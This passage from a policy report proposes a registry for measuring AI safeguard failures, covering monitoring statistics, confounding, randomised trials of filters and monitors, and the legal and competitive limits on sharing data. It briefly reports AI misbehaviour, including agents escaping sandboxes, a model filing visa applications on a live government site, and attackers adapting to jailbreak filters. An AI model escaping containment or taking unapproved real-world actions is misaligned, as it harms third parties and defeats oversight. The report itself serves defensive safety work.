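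A lower limit detects an increase in failures sooner but gives more false alarms. With a limit of 5, A, which expects 29 failures a month, would detect a doubling after about 12 days on average and have a false alarm about once every two years. A limit of 3 would cut the delay to about six days but give a false alarm roughly every three months. C, which expects two failures a month, would take about six months to detect a doubling with a limit of 5.

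An alarm shows that failures have risen relative to the prediction, but not why. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish several possible causes. The inputs may have changed, for example if the tutoring service's students start writing in Spanish. Harmful requests may have become more common. The meaning of a request may also have changed, as when a harmless-looking phrase becomes part of a new jailbreak. A deployer can test for a change in its inputs without judging which requests were harmful, then have reviewers check whether performance has dropped by more than an agreed amount.

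Dolin and colleagues designed their tests for medical models that make predictions, and say the tests do not yet cover generative AI or agents. The tests would probably transfer more easily to a filter that sorts messages into safe and unsafe than to a monitor that follows an agent through a long task. In either case, declines in performance are hard to detect when they are gradual or affect only a small group of users.

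The registry can help a deployer interpret its alarm. If only one member's failures have risen, the likely causes are local, such as a changed setting or a new audit that finds more failures. If ten members' failures rise in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a new attack or an update to a model they all use.

### What adjustment cannot repair

Adjustment can correct only for differences that the registry records. Suppose deployer D receives 10,000 high-risk requests and, at the pooled rate, expects 20 failures. The record doesn't show that 2,000 of these requests come from a professional gang that gets past an average filter 1% of the time, causing 20 failures. The other 8,000 requests cause 12. D's ratio of actual to expected failures is 32/20, or 1.6, which is outside the 95% limits even though its filter is average. If the gang keeps sending requests, more data will make the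 wrong conclusion look more certain.

Even hospitals, which record far more about each patient than a deployer could about each user, have this problem. The model Termorshuizen and colleagues used omits a stroke's location and size, so they treat a persistently high death ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of poor care. A safeguard registry should do the same, and its investigators could look for signs of skilled attackers that the standard record omits.

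Risk labels are a more serious weakness if deployers assign their own. Suppose A relabels 5,000 of its 90,000 low-risk requests as high-risk. Its expected failures rise from 29 to 38.5, and its ratio falls from 1.21 to 0.91. Relabelling 5% of its requests has moved A from worse than average to better, though its actual number of failures has not changed. This could happen without cheating, because two honest companies could disagree about whether a question on computer security is high-risk.

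Using the filter's own risk score as the label would also be a mistake, because a filter that treats many harmless requests as dangerous would raise its deployer's expected failures and so improve the deployer's ratio. The steward could instead run one classifier of its own on every member's requests, or have reviewers label a random sample without knowing which company it came from or what the safeguard did. Either method would make the labels more consistent, although the steward's classifier could still be worse at recognising danger in some languages or industries than in others.

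A deployer's case mix can also depend on its safeguard. If attackers learn that B's filter is easy to beat and move there, B will receive more high-risk requests. The adjustment will raise B's expected failures to match, so B's ratio might not change even though its weak filter attracted the attackers. The registry should therefore publish the number of high-risk requests and the crude failure rate alongside the ratio, so that a sudden influx of attacks is visible.

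## Estimating whether a safeguard caused the difference

Companies that install a safeguard often differ from the rest in other ways. So even when a fair ranking shows that some deployers have fewer failures than expected given their users and threats, it cannot show that a particular safeguard is the reason.

In this invented example, 20 deployers handle equal traffic. Only ten face serious threats, and half of the 20 have adopted a new safeguard.

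| Failures per 10,000 requests | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High-threat deployers | 20 (eight deployers) | 40 (two deployers) |
| Low-threat deployers | 2 (two deployers) | 4 (eight deployers) |
| Average | 16.4 | 11.2 |

The safeguard halves failures at both kinds of deployer. But adopters average 46% more failures than non-adopters, which makes the safeguard look harmful, because eight of the ten adopters face serious threats, compared with two of the ten non-adopters. This is confounding, which occurs when a comparison is distorted because the groups differ in something else that affects the outcome. If all 20 deployers used the safeguard, they would average 11 failures per 10,000 requests, and if none did, they would average 22.

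Something similar happens in computer security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures, points out that financial firms are frequent victims despite investing in the best protection, because attackers target them more. Confounding can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. A careful company may buy a good filter, train its clerks well and restrict its agents' permissions, and a simple comparison would credit the filter with the results of all three.

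### Safeguards that arrive together and attackers who move

Companies often change several things at once. After a bad incident, a bank might install a filter, restrict its agent's permissions and add a second round of human approval in the same week. If its failures then halve, the bank cannot tell from its own data how much each change contributed. The registry could be used to estimate this only if other members had adopted the same measures separately. A model update in the same month as a new filter can also obscure the filter's effect, because the new model may refuse more harmful requests even without the filter.

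Attackers also adapt, so a filter that stops 80% of attacks in its first month might stop only 30% by its sixth, once people have shared ways around it. An estimate should therefore state when the filter was measured and for how long. A small trial could miss the decline, because attackers who encounter a new filter on only 1% of their requests have little reason to study it.

Most methods for estimating effects assume that one participant's treatment does not change another's outcome. This is usually reasonable for hip implants, but it can fail for safeguards because attackers may move to an easier target. A bank's new filter, for example, may send thieves to another bank.

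In a hypothetical example, ten identical banks each face 100 attacks a month, of which 10% succeed. A new filter cuts the success rate to 5%. When five banks install it, 60 of the 100 monthly attacks on each protected bank move to an unprotected one.

| | Attacks per bank | Successful attacks per bank | Total at all ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bank has the filter | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Five banks have it | 40 with the filter, 160 without | 2 with the filter, 16 without | 90 |
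| All ten banks have it | 100 | 5 | 50 |

In the middle row, the ten banks together suffer only 10% fewer successful attacks than before, although comparing the protected banks with the unprotected ones suggests that the filter prevents 88%. If every bank installed the filter, attackers would have no easier bank to move to, and successful attacks would fall by 50%. A bank deciding for itself might reasonably care most about the 88% figure, but a regulator deciding whether to require the filter needs the 50% figure.

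In every row, 5% of attacks succeed with the filter and 10% succeed without it. A registry that could count attacks would therefore measure the filter's own performance correctly even while attackers were moving. But deployers often cannot count the attacks they fail to recognise. The comparison can also understate what the filter achieved, because unprotected banks benefit too if one bank's filter exposes a gang and every bank then closes the gang's accounts.

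### Comparing adopters with similar non-adopters

The easiest way to reduce confounding is an adjusted comparison, which compares adopters with similar non-adopters. When only the threat level matters, analysts can use a table like the first one above. When dozens of characteristics matter, they often calculate a propensity score, the chance that a deployer with those characteristics would adopt the safeguard. They then match each adopter with a non-adopter that has a similar score.

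Adjustment works only if the registry has recorded everything important that affects both adoption and failures. Case-mix ratios depend on a similar assumption. The assumption would fail if banks bought the filter after private warnings of an attack, because the registry would not include those warnings. Adjustment also requires similar deployers with and without the safeguard. If all ten high-threat deployers had adopted it, adjustment could not show how they would have done without it.

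Analysts should adjust only for conditions that existed before a deployer adopted the safeguard. For example, a filter may reduce the number of suspicious requests that reach the model. If analysts compared only deployers whose models received equal numbers of these requests, their estimate would leave out part of the filter's benefit.

Emulating a target trial makes this kind of comparison more rigorous. Analysts first write the protocol for the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would start and which outcomes would count. They then follow that protocol as closely as existing records allow.

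The protocol prevents mistakes that are easy to make when analyzing past data. Suppose 20 deployers install a filter in January. Five average 60 failures per 10,000 requests that spring and remove the filter by June. The other 15 keep it and average 20. An analyst who compares current users of the filter with similar companies that never used it would find a rate of 20 among the users. A trial would count all 20 deployers from the day they installed it, and their average would be 30. If the similar companies also averaged 30, the filter did nothing, although it would appear to prevent a third of failures in the first comparison.

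Emulation still depends on the same assumption as an ordinary adjusted comparison. A well-written protocol cannot adjust for a warning that nobody recorded.

### Using what happened before

A registry that has followed its members for some time can also compare each adopter with its own past. A before-and-after comparison with controls takes the change at adopters and subtracts the change at deployers that did not adopt the safeguard, to account for whatever else was happening over the same period. The next table shows an example with made-up numbers of failures per 10,000 requests.

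| | Before | After | Change | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 30 | 18 | −12 | 0.60 |
| Others | 20 | 17 | −3 | 0.85 |

Failures per 10,000 requests fell by 12 among the adopters and by 3 among the others, so the estimated effect is −12 − (−3) = −9 failures per 10,000 requests. Analysts can also compare each group's ratio of later to earlier failure rates. That gives 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71, which means the safeguard prevented about 29% of failures.

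These answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about how often the adopters would have had failures without the safeguard. Subtraction assumes that their failures per 10,000 requests would have fallen by 3, as the others' did, from 30 to 27, so the safeguard prevented 9. The ratio assumes that they would have fallen by 15%, from 30 to 25.5, so the safeguard prevented 7.5. Analysts should choose between the two methods before they see the results.

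This design cancels out permanent differences between the two groups, even if nobody recorded them. For example, a bank that always attracts more thieves than a tutoring service will do so both before and after the safeguard is introduced. The design requires only that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the safeguard. Osborne and colleagues used a version of it on the surgical registry NSQIP and found that the trend at non-member hospitals accounted for most of the members' apparent gains.

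Analysts can check whether failure rates among adopters and non-adopters moved together in earlier months, but that does not guarantee they would have continued to do so without the safeguard. If the adopters bought the safeguard after an unusually bad month, their failures would probably have fallen anyway, and a comparison with that month would credit the safeguard for the drop. Using an average of several earlier months as the baseline reduces this error. A second safeguard or a model update that reached only the adopters would also distort the estimate.

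Attackers who switch targets can make the control group a poor comparison. If thieves who left the adopters raised the non-adopters' rate from 15 to 17, the non-adopters would otherwise have improved by 5 instead of 3, and the safeguard's effect on the adopters would be −7 instead of −9. Changes in detection can also distort the estimate. If the safeguard includes better logging, which raises the share of failures the adopters notice from 40% to 60%, their recorded rates of 30 and 18 would correspond to true rates of 75 and 30. Their failures would then have fallen by 60%, not the recorded 40%.

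### Spreading out the start dates

If everyone starts using a safeguard at the same time, anything else that happened that month could explain the result. A staggered rollout introduces the safeguard to different deployers, or to different offices of one company, at different times, so those still waiting serve as controls for those that have started. If one group starts in February, another in May and a third in August, the effect of a model update in May can be confused with the safeguard's effect only in the May group.

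The order in which groups receive the safeguard must be unrelated to how their failures would have changed without it. A company that starts with its most troubled offices breaks this rule, so drawing lots is better. Every office still gets the safeguard eventually, which makes the design easier to accept than a trial that leaves some offices without it.

The analysis can go wrong if the safeguard's effect changes over time. In a final invented rollout, two groups would each have 30 failures per 10,000 requests without the safeguard. The safeguard lowers that rate by ten in its first three months, but by only four in the next three because attackers adapt. The early group starts in January, so its rate is 20 from January to March and 26 from April to June. The late group starts in April, and its rate falls from 30 to 20.

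An analyst who used the early group as the control in April would see the late group improve by 10 while the control got worse by 6, and would estimate an effect of −16 when the true effect was −10. Comparing each group only with groups that have not yet started avoids this mistake, but leaves no controls once the last group starts. A staggered rollout may therefore measure the safeguard's effect well in the first few months but provide little evidence of how it performs after attackers have had a year to study it.

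### Letting chance decide

In a randomised comparison, the safeguard is assigned to companies at random. Companies that are careful, often targeted or recently attacked are then equally likely to land in either group. With enough participants, the groups will be similar even in ways that nobody recorded, which statistical adjustment cannot guarantee.

Randomisation can also separate the effects of safeguards that companies usually install together. A factorial trial randomly assigns each participant to have the filter or not and, independently, to have the monitor or not, which creates four groups. Suppose the failure rates per 10,000 are 40 with neither, 20 with the filter, 30 with the monitor and 18 with both. The filter prevents 20 failures by itself but only 12 alongside the monitor, so a company that already has a good monitor would gain less from buying the filter.

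Random assignment removes confounding, but other problems remain. Staff may switch off the safeguard they were supposed to use, and one group may record failures more thoroughly than the other. Attackers can move from one group to the other. The trial's result may not apply to companies that declined to take part.

### How often observational answers match experiments

Medicine has the best evidence on how far to trust the weaker designs, because researchers can often compare results from those designs with those of a randomised trial. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used US insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials.

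One of the trials, LEADER, tested a diabetes drug. In the raw insurance data, patients who took the drug had a 43% lower rate of serious cardiovascular events than the comparison group. After the researchers matched the two groups on their medical histories, the difference shrank to 18%, compared with 13% in the trial itself. Confounding therefore accounted for most of the raw difference, and matching removed most of the error.

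Across the project, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. About two-thirds of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. Some were badly wrong. The IMPACT trial, which tested a treatment for chronic lung disease, found a 15% lower rate of its main outcome, while the insurance data suggested a 13% higher rate.

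The emulations agreed with the trials much more when the researchers could copy the trial's design closely. The correlation was 0.93 in those 16 cases and 0.53 in the other 16. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the overall correlation of 0.82. They had also chosen trials that insurance data could imitate well, so 0.82 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

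A wider review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. On average, the emulations neither overestimated nor underestimated treatment benefits. Those errors cancelled out across many studies, though, so a company with a single estimate could still be far off in either direction. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, also found close agreement on average but large differences between many individual results.

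Online advertising is a closer parallel to AI, because software decides in a fraction of a second who sees an advertisement. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) examined 663 Facebook experiments that had withheld a campaign from randomly chosen users. The researchers then set those users aside and tried to estimate each campaign's effect by comparing the remaining users who had seen it with those who had not, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests and recent online activity.

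The table gives the median increase that the advertisements seemed to cause.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching on propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method made the typical effect on final steps look almost five times as large as it was. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistics. Facebook's auctions tend to show advertisements to people who seem likely to respond, based on details about each person and auction that advertising platforms typically do not keep. Without those details, the methods could not correct for why a particular person saw the advertisement, even with billions of observations.

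AI companies could easily repeat this problem. If a company sends only suspicious requests to its best monitor, the monitor might look useless or even harmful, because those requests would have caused more failures anyway. To adjust for this, the registry would need each request's risk score at the moment the software chose the monitor, along with anything else that influenced the choice. If every request scoring above 70 goes to the monitor, analysts could also compare requests scoring 69 with those scoring 71, which should be nearly alike. The result would apply only to requests near the cut-off.

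### What studies of security controls have found

Cybersecurity controls are the nearest existing equivalent to AI safeguards, and the evidence on them is much poorer than in medicine. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that a 2021 review by Woods and Böhme found an answer to which controls reduce harm "unavailable based on current evidence". The newer paper, itself a review, added reports from insurers and security companies. Across its 18 studies, none of which was a randomised trial, the measures most consistently associated with fewer incidents were reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers and installing security updates quickly.

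Results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a phone code, show how hard these studies are to interpret. Microsoft's data suggest that it reduces the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared organisations on 11 controls, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. This may be because organisations use it inconsistently or because Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. Marsh also examined each control without adjusting for the others.

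Another result points to confounding. Among organisations hit by ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. Multi-factor authentication doesn't obviously help a company recover its files without paying. The difference is probably because well-run organisations both adopt it and keep good recovery plans.

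A safeguard registry could routinely check for bias by comparing members on outcomes the safeguard can't affect. Suppose members with a filter against prompt injection also had fewer server failures. The filter could not have prevented those, so the difference would suggest that members with the filter are better run, and that the registry's adjustment had missed this. RCT-DUPLICATE also used outcomes on which the treatment's effect was already known to look for bias that remained after adjustment.

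*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that people can worry too much about causation, because a correlation is more convincing when engineers understand how a control works. This is a good argument for installing security updates, which close known holes and have support from several studies. It is much less help to a company choosing between two filters that work in similar ways, because a modest difference in failures could easily come from differences between the companies that bought them.

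### A trial inside a heart registry

In Swedish cardiology, a misleading observational result changed practice. In the 2000s, an adjusted analysis of the national registry suggested that drug-coated stents increased the risk of death within a year, compared with bare metal ones. Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, report that drug-coated stents fell from about 60% of stents used in Sweden in 2005 to 15% in 2007. Long-term results from randomised trials did not confirm the higher risk.

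The next major question was about thrombus aspiration, in which a doctor sucks a clot out of a blocked heart artery before widening it. A single-hospital randomised trial of 1,071 patients had suggested that aspiration saved lives, but an adjusted analysis of Swedish patients treated between 2005 and 2010 had found higher mortality among those who received it.

To settle the question, cardiologists put a randomised trial, TASTE, inside the registry. When a patient arrived with a heart attack, the doctor entered the usual details. Buccheri and colleagues explain that the registry's software helped check the patient's eligibility, then assigned the treatment within seconds. The registry and Sweden's population records supplied the outcomes, so hospitals did not have to arrange separate follow-up visits.

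*Thrombus Aspiration during ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Fröbert, Lagerqvist and colleagues, 2013) reported on 7,244 patients from all 29 Swedish hospitals that performed the procedure and one hospital each in Iceland and Denmark. Within 30 days, 2.8% of those assigned to aspiration had died, compared with 3.0% of the rest. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 28% lower rate of death to a 22% higher one, so aspiration could still have had a modest effect in either direction. Swedish doctors largely abandoned routine aspiration before European guidelines advised against it.

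The trial was also cheap. In an interview with NEJM (2013), Lauer, speaking for a US government funder of heart research, put its extra cost at about $300,000 and said a traditional trial would easily have cost tens of millions. The saving depended on an existing registry with nearly complete records and a reliable way to learn who had died. A similar trial of AI safeguards would first require building an equivalent registry, without a national record of failures to rely on.

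Patients who did not join the trial were much sicker, partly because those too ill to give consent could not take part. In the 30 days after treatment, 10.6% of non-participants died, compared with 2.9% of participants. The organisers had expected a death rate of 6.3%, based on the registry's figures for all such patients, and had to raise their enrolment target from 5,000 to more than 7,000 when fewer patients died. The organisers of a safeguard trial could make the same mistake if they set its size using the failure rate across the whole registry and only the most careful deployers then joined.

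Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) later used TASTE to test observational methods in *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*. They emulated the trial with 18,222 patients from the same registry whom doctors had treated before or after it, adjusting for hospital, age, other illnesses, medicines and the state of the patient's arteries. Deaths within a year were 9% more common with aspiration, with an interval from 4% less common to 24% more common. In the trial, they were 6% less common with aspiration, with an interval from 22% less common to 15% more common.

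Matthews and colleagues counted this as agreement because both results suggest no benefit and would lead a doctor to the same decision. They then used the registry to follow patients for three years, longer than the trial had reported, and again found no benefit. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of no effect, and the researchers already knew the trial's result. The registry also had no direct measure of clot size, which affects both the choice of treatment and the risk of death.

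A safeguard registry could still copy the approach by running one randomised comparison of two filters, checking whether its observational method gives a similar answer, and then using that method for languages or industries the trial did not cover. It would need to repeat the check after major model updates, since companies' reasons for choosing a filter would change too.

### A randomised safety net in Nairobi

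Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has already randomised access to an AI safety tool in everyday use. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, with a red alert for serious ones. It checks for clinicians' errors rather than an AI system's, but a similar trial could test an agent monitor or an approval step.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout from January to April 2025 in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", logging the warnings it would have given without showing them. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool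 used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covered 39,849 visits but only 106 clinicians, so a few unusually good or bad clinicians could have affected the comparison.

Shadow mode also showed that, in the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many serious issues unresolved as those who could not. Penda then added coaching, told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues and praised those who used the tool well. The final results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the encouragement. To separate them, Penda would have needed another group that had the tool without the encouragement.

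### When it is acceptable to vary a safeguard at random

Many useful trials would not require anyone to remove a protection that works. This matters because no responsible company would switch off its filter against weapons instructions for half its users to measure the filter's effect.

A trial is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about which option is better. Before TASTE, some Swedish hospitals used aspiration routinely and others left it to the doctor, so patients were already being treated differently for no settled reason. Companies face similar uncertainty when they choose between two filters, or between a strict setting that blocks more legitimate requests and a looser one that misses more attacks. But evidence can resolve that uncertainty. Now that Claude Code's classifier has caught far more planted commands than human testers did, it would be harder to justify assigning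 users to manual approval alone for risky work.

Companies can often add protection at random instead of removing it. A bank could keep its usual clerk for every refund and send a random tenth to a second clerk. Counting the fraudulent refunds that the second clerk stops after the first approved them would show the bank how much a second approval helps, and no customer would have less protection than before. Companies can also randomize a rollout. If a company can train only half its staff on a new monitor this month, it can choose them by lot, which is at least as fair as starting with head office.

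Shadow mode suits a new safeguard whose false blocks might cause harm. The company records what the safeguard would have stopped while the existing protections stay in place. This measures the safeguard's decisions, but not how staff or attackers would respond to them. The company also needs a rule for what to do when the safeguard detects a serious threat, because it would be indefensible to ignore a warning that an agent is about to delete a hospital's records in order to avoid disturbing the experiment.

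The limits on these tests should depend on how severe the possible harm is and who would suffer it. A bank could reasonably test two ways of checking refunds under $20 if it covers every loss itself. Testing safeguards against scams is harder to justify, because the victims may be strangers who never used the product and had no chance to refuse. Companies can study those safeguards with planted cases that cannot hurt anyone, as Anthropic did with commands that could not run.

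The consent a trial needs depends on how far it departs from normal practice. In TASTE, patients agreed orally before the procedure and confirmed it in writing within 24 hours. In Nairobi, the ethics committee did not require new consent from patients, who had already agreed to research use of their records. It reasoned that their care was no different from what they would have received during the rollout, and that the data were routine and stripped of identifiers. An AI company might make a similar case for comparing two approved filters, but not for removing one. It could tell users that it tests different safeguards without saying which accounts have which, since revealing the assignments would help attackers.

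Someone other than the company should be able to stop the trial. In TASTE, a committee examined the results partway through and could have recommended ending the trial early. A safeguard trial would need more frequent checks, because a new jailbreak can spread in days. The steward could set a limit on serious failures in advance and restore the stronger safeguard for everyone if either group exceeded it.

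A trial can randomise requests, accounts or companies. If software randomly assigns each request to a filter, an attacker whose first attempt fails can repeat it until it reaches the weaker filter. Assigning whole accounts makes this harder, but attackers can open new ones. Assigning whole companies avoids both problems, but it requires many more participants, and attackers may still move between companies.

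To measure that movement, the registry could randomise in two steps. It would first assign countries at random to have either 20% or 80% of their participating banks get the new filter, then choose the banks within each country at random. If unprotected banks suffer more successful attacks in the 80% countries than in the 20% countries, the filter is probably pushing attackers towards them. This assumes that attackers rarely move between countries, which is more plausible for a scam that depends on a local language than for a jailbreak that works everywhere.

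## Why companies withhold safety data and what the law allows

Even a well-designed registry will fail if companies refuse to send it data. A company might withhold data on its safeguard failures because it fears losing customers, being sued, helping attackers or revealing trade secrets. A registry can reduce each of these risks, but by different means, so its organisers need to know which fears are well founded.

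### Testing four reasons for withholding

A company that reports incidents honestly can face embarrassment that a rival would avoid by never searching its logs. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer reports that a White House task force then declared that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Philadelphia's police also criticised Anthropic's delay in reporting the false murder tip.

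Companies have this fear only if they expect to be publicly identified, so organisers can test it by offering to hide members' identities from everyone except the steward. Many hospitals accept that arrangement in the surgical registry NSQIP. A company that still refuses either expects leaks or has another reason for withholding its data.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove, because a court can order a steward to hand over its files. A candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

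California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a company had told a registry in spring that agents had escaped from the same sandbox three times, and a fourth escape in summer harmed someone, the spring records would be strong evidence that the company could have foreseen the fourth escape. The suit therefore gives company lawyers a reason to keep such records short, although it does not show that candour gets companies sued, since victims can also reveal a break-in.

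A court can usually obtain a company's logs and emails even without a registry. A registry would also show that someone at the company had classified the event as a failure, and a lawyer could use it to show, for example, that similar companies failed half as often. The comparison would help a company with a better record than its peers.

Shared data would help attackers if it included the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works or a current list of the banks with the weakest filters. A count of last spring's failures across 30 banks would be almost useless to them. Secrecy can also backfire, because the people who discovered a jailbreak may already be sharing it while other deployers don't know about it. A registry could send a jailbreak's exact wording only to members' security teams.

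Companies may also withhold data to protect trade secrets. A filter's design and training data may be worth protecting, but the registry needs only a version number. The number of exposures is more sensitive. If a bank reports 120,000 customer messages in June and 150,000 in July, a rival could infer that its business is growing. The steward could keep these totals from other members, and encrypted pooling could hide them even from the steward. If a company still won't share a failure rate without volumes or designs, it probably has a reason other than trade secrets.

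### What companies tell investors

Companies also say little about AI failures that are already public. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States. It then searched the reports each company filed with the US securities regulator in the 12 months after each incident.

Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and 84 of those warnings covered both the technology and the harm. The researchers also read the full filings for 40 incidents they had coded as undisclosed and found no disclosures that their searches had missed.

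The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large costs or formal legal action. For example, the reported financial effects were about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 with limited harm, which is too few to tell whether severity affects disclosure.

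These results are weak evidence that companies were hiding anything. The press had already covered the incidents, and US companies generally have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A chatbot error that briefly embarrasses Alphabet may not meet that standard. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their figures do not imply that any company broke the law. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, also account for 238 of the incidents, although the pattern barely changes without the largest contributors.

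The study shows that a disclosure duty designed for investors produces almost no usable safety data. It also suggests that fear of publicity only partly explains companies' silence, because leaving a well-known incident out of a filing does little to keep it secret.

### Why each company would rather read than contribute

A company could think a registry is worthwhile and still prefer that others supply the data. Suppose that when one of two companies contributes its data, it loses 2 units in staff time and legal risk, and the other company gains 5 units.

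| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| **A does not** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Both companies are better off if they both contribute than if neither does. But whatever B does, A saves 2 units by withholding its data, and B faces the same choice. If each considers only its own gain, neither contributes.

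Reciprocal access changes this by letting only contributors read the results. A company that withholds its data then gets nothing, so if B contributes, A does better by contributing too (3 units instead of 0). But if B stays out, A still loses 2 units by contributing. A will therefore join only if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to join.

Reciprocity therefore makes it easier to keep a registry going than to start one. Conditional pledges could help at the start. For example, 20 banks could each promise to send data once at least 10 have signed, so no bank risks being the only contributor.

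Large companies may need another reason to join. If A is so large that B's data are worth only 1 unit to it, A loses 1 unit even when both contribute. A big developer can already measure its false blocks precisely from its own traffic, so it may see little benefit in the pool. Pressure from customers or insurers, or the chance to learn about failures that even a large company seldom sees, might persuade it to join.

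Members could also abuse the reciprocity rule by submitting careless data and reading everyone else's. Access should therefore depend on passing an audit. The steward should exempt urgent warnings from the rule, because withholding news of a working attack from a non-member would harm that company's customers.

### What competitors may exchange

Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers. It also restricts exchanges of information that make either practice easier. If five AI companies tell one another what they will charge next month, each can raise its price with less fear that the others will undercut it.

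The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an exchange of planned prices as so harmful that the Commission does not have to prove it affected the market. They treat exchanges of aggregated or historic data that reveal no individual company's strategy as much less of a problem. They set no fixed age at which data become historic, because markets change at different speeds.

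US courts usually assess information exchanges case by case, weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. US antitrust agencies once gave health-care providers a more exact test for surveys of prices and wages. They would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25% of that data. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so meeting the conditions no longer brings the same assurance, but it is still a cautious way to design a registry. A registry in which one company supplied half of all exposures would not meet the conditions.

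Sharing data through a third party does not by itself make the exchange lawful. In 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat processors and sold them detailed reports. The department alleged that the reports helped processors coordinate, and that processors could work out which company was behind supposedly anonymous figures.

The table applies these principles to a safeguard registry.

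| Information | Riskier exchange | Safer exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a safeguard | The price each member pays its supplier | The extra computing time per request, averaged across members |
| Changes to products | The date a rival plans to launch a new agent | The version already in use when a failure occurred |
| Exposures | A named company's traffic last week, by type of customer | Totals for a large group, published months later |
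| Failures | A named company's current failure rate, sent to its rivals | Each member's own rate beside a group average |

Delays of several months would make a registry much less useful, since a filter may change several times in that time. But the delay is needed mainly for commercially sensitive data. A description of a new jailbreak contains no prices or business plans, so members have a good case for sharing it at once. In 2014, the US agencies similarly stated that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

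Members also have to be careful about how they respond to the data. If the data shows that a filter works badly, each bank can decide on its own to stop buying it, but if the banks agree to stop together, the filter's maker could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In 2026 much of the argument in Washington was about a more drastic kind of cooperation, in which AI companies would slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow this. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out.

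Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US antitrust agencies, raised a related objection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. This objection is strong against an agreement among a few leading companies to delay new models, which could protect their market position. It is much weaker against a registry of past failures that is open to small companies and leaves each member free to release what it likes.

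Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The exemption would probably cover reports of an agent escaping a sandbox, but it might not cover reports of a filter blocking legitimate refunds or a clerk approving fraudulent ones. A general safeguard registry therefore could not rely on it for every report.

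Accounts of the proposal's progress do not fully agree. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited an unnamed person as saying that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its version lists no such exemption among the AI provisions, though the summary may be incomplete.

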